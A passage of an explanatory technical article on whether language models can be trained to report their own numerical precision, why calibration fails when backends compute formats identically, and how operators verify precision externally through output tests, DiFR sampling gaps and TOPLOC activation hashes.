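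Such mixtures are common. Q4_K_M, a popular format for running models on personal computers, stores some parts of a model more precisely than others. One version of Qwen's trained neurons classified Q4_K_M as bf16 all eight times, while the retrained version classified it as 4-bit seven times out of eight. The models also misidentified formats that weren't in their training. Like Izawa and colleagues' adapter, the sensor identifies particular formats and doesn't measure how coarse they are. It also has no way to indicate uncertainty.

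The sensor has to be calibrated for each backend, the combination of software and chip that carries out the arithmetic. Dai and Fan had trained it for an ARM processor, and on three other backends the models were right only 44% to 78% of the time. After retraining with codes from the ARM processor and an Nvidia GPU, Qwen got 216 out of 216 right on the ARM processor and 209 on the GPU. On an Intel-type processor, whose codes weren't in the training, it got 167.

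### When two formats run identically

Calibration cannot distinguish between formats that a backend computes in the same way. On Apple's Metal backend, the software converts fp32 numbers to half precision before multiplying them, so the computation is practically the same for an fp32 file and an fp16 file of these models. Dai and Fan asked each model 24 questions in each format.

| Model on Metal | Right when the file was fp32 | Right when the file was fp16 | Total |
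|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 24 of 48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 | 24 of 48 |

Both models were right exactly half the time, as in the example of the two data centres. Qwen always answered "fp32" and Llama did so three-quarters of the time, regardless of the file's format. A better sensor couldn't help them detect the format, because it no longer affects the computation.

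Other facts about infrastructure can be sorted by whether they have any route into the computation.

| Fact | Possible route |
|---|---|
| Type of chip | Different rounding or order of operations |
| Number of chips sharing the model | Different order of operations |
| How busy the server is | Number of requests processed together |
| Number of copies running elsewhere | None, unless it changes how busy this server is |
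| Location of the data centre | None |
| Overheating that only slows the chip down | None |

Zhang and colleagues identified the type of GPU from a model's output probabilities with 83.9% to 100% accuracy when they had their own copy of the model. But in their tests on image models, they couldn't distinguish two Nvidia GPUs, the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti, because the two did the calculations identically.

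The effects of chips and server load can be large. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and number of requests processed together. With bf16 and a temperature of zero, accuracy on a maths competition varied by up to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

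The same paper describes software that makes each result independent of how many requests the chip handles together, but makes matrix multiplication about 20% slower. On a server running that software, a model would lose any evidence rounding might have given it about how busy the server was.

### Checking precision from outside

An operator or customer who wants to know a model's precision doesn't have to rely on a built-in sensor.

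| Method | What it measures | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in report | Rounding of the special token in the first layers | A modified model, calibrated for the backend |
| Configuration label | The setting that someone chose or declared | An accurate record |
| Output test | Whether the text fits a reference version | The reference version and enough text |
| Activation hash | Whether the activations match a recomputation | The reference version and a provider that records hashes |

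A precision label can be wrong without anyone lying. On Metal, a file labelled fp32 runs in half precision. *Beyond Bitwidth* (2026) notes that 4-bit and 8-bit weights can both run through a software routine with the same name, so its checks separately record the weight type and how activations are treated. A label can also describe the wrong model. The endpoint that Parikh found running Gemma 4 under the name Llama 4 Maverick had declared its precision as fp8, an 8-bit floating-point format.

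Numerical precision is hard to detect from a model's output because it leaves only weak traces in the text. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the replies of original models from those of 8-bit versions, but accuracy stayed near 50%, the same as guessing. Detection also depends on the prompt. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that one type of request with highly varied answers exposed the 4-bit version of a small Qwen model in 42% of replies. Another type with less varied answers did so in only 6%, close to the false-alarm rate of 5%.

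A much more sensitive test is possible if the provider shares the random numbers it used for sampling. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use the fact that common software picks a token by adding a random number *g*ᵢ, multiplied by the temperature *T*, to each token's score *u*ᵢ and taking the highest total. A checker with the same model and random numbers can calculate how far the provider's token *c* fell short:

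gap = maxᵢ(*u*ᵢ + *Tg*ᵢ) − (*u*_c + *Tg*_c)

Suppose the totals are 2.1 for "cat" and 1.9 for "dog". If the provider's model wrote "dog", the gap is 0.2, which ordinary rounding differences might explain. A gap of 2 would be much harder to explain. Karvonen and colleagues could detect 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly by averaging the gaps over 300 tokens.

Smaller changes took thousands of tokens to detect, because often more than 95% of the tokens matched those in the correct version. Ordinary software differences can also look like quantisation. For one model, a widely used software library produced differences about as large as those from storing intermediate results in 8 bits. Someone has to decide how much difference is acceptable before such a test can be used to pass or fail a model.

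Activation hashes avoid relying on text, which is only a weak signal of precision. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records the 128 largest activations in the last layer once every 32 tokens and compresses them into 258 bytes. A checker runs the same text through the reference model and compares the values. The method reliably caught bf16 runs presented as fp32, but fp32 runs presented as bf16 passed the check. The difference between fp8 and bf16 was so small that the check might distinguish them only when the provider and checker use the same type of chip and software. Karvonen and colleagues' version, which compresses the activations differently, needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantisation.

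A matching hash shows that the right model could have processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider could generate a reply with a cheaper model and then run that reply once through the advertised model to produce valid hashes. Processing a finished reply is faster than generating one, so this could save money.

The built-in report needs no reference model when someone uses it, but it offers little protection against a dishonest provider, who controls the prompt and the software and could overwrite the code as Dai and Fan did. An honest provider could also disable the sensor by accidentally leaving the special token out of the prompt. When Dai and Fan left it out, the models still reported a precision, but usually the wrong one.
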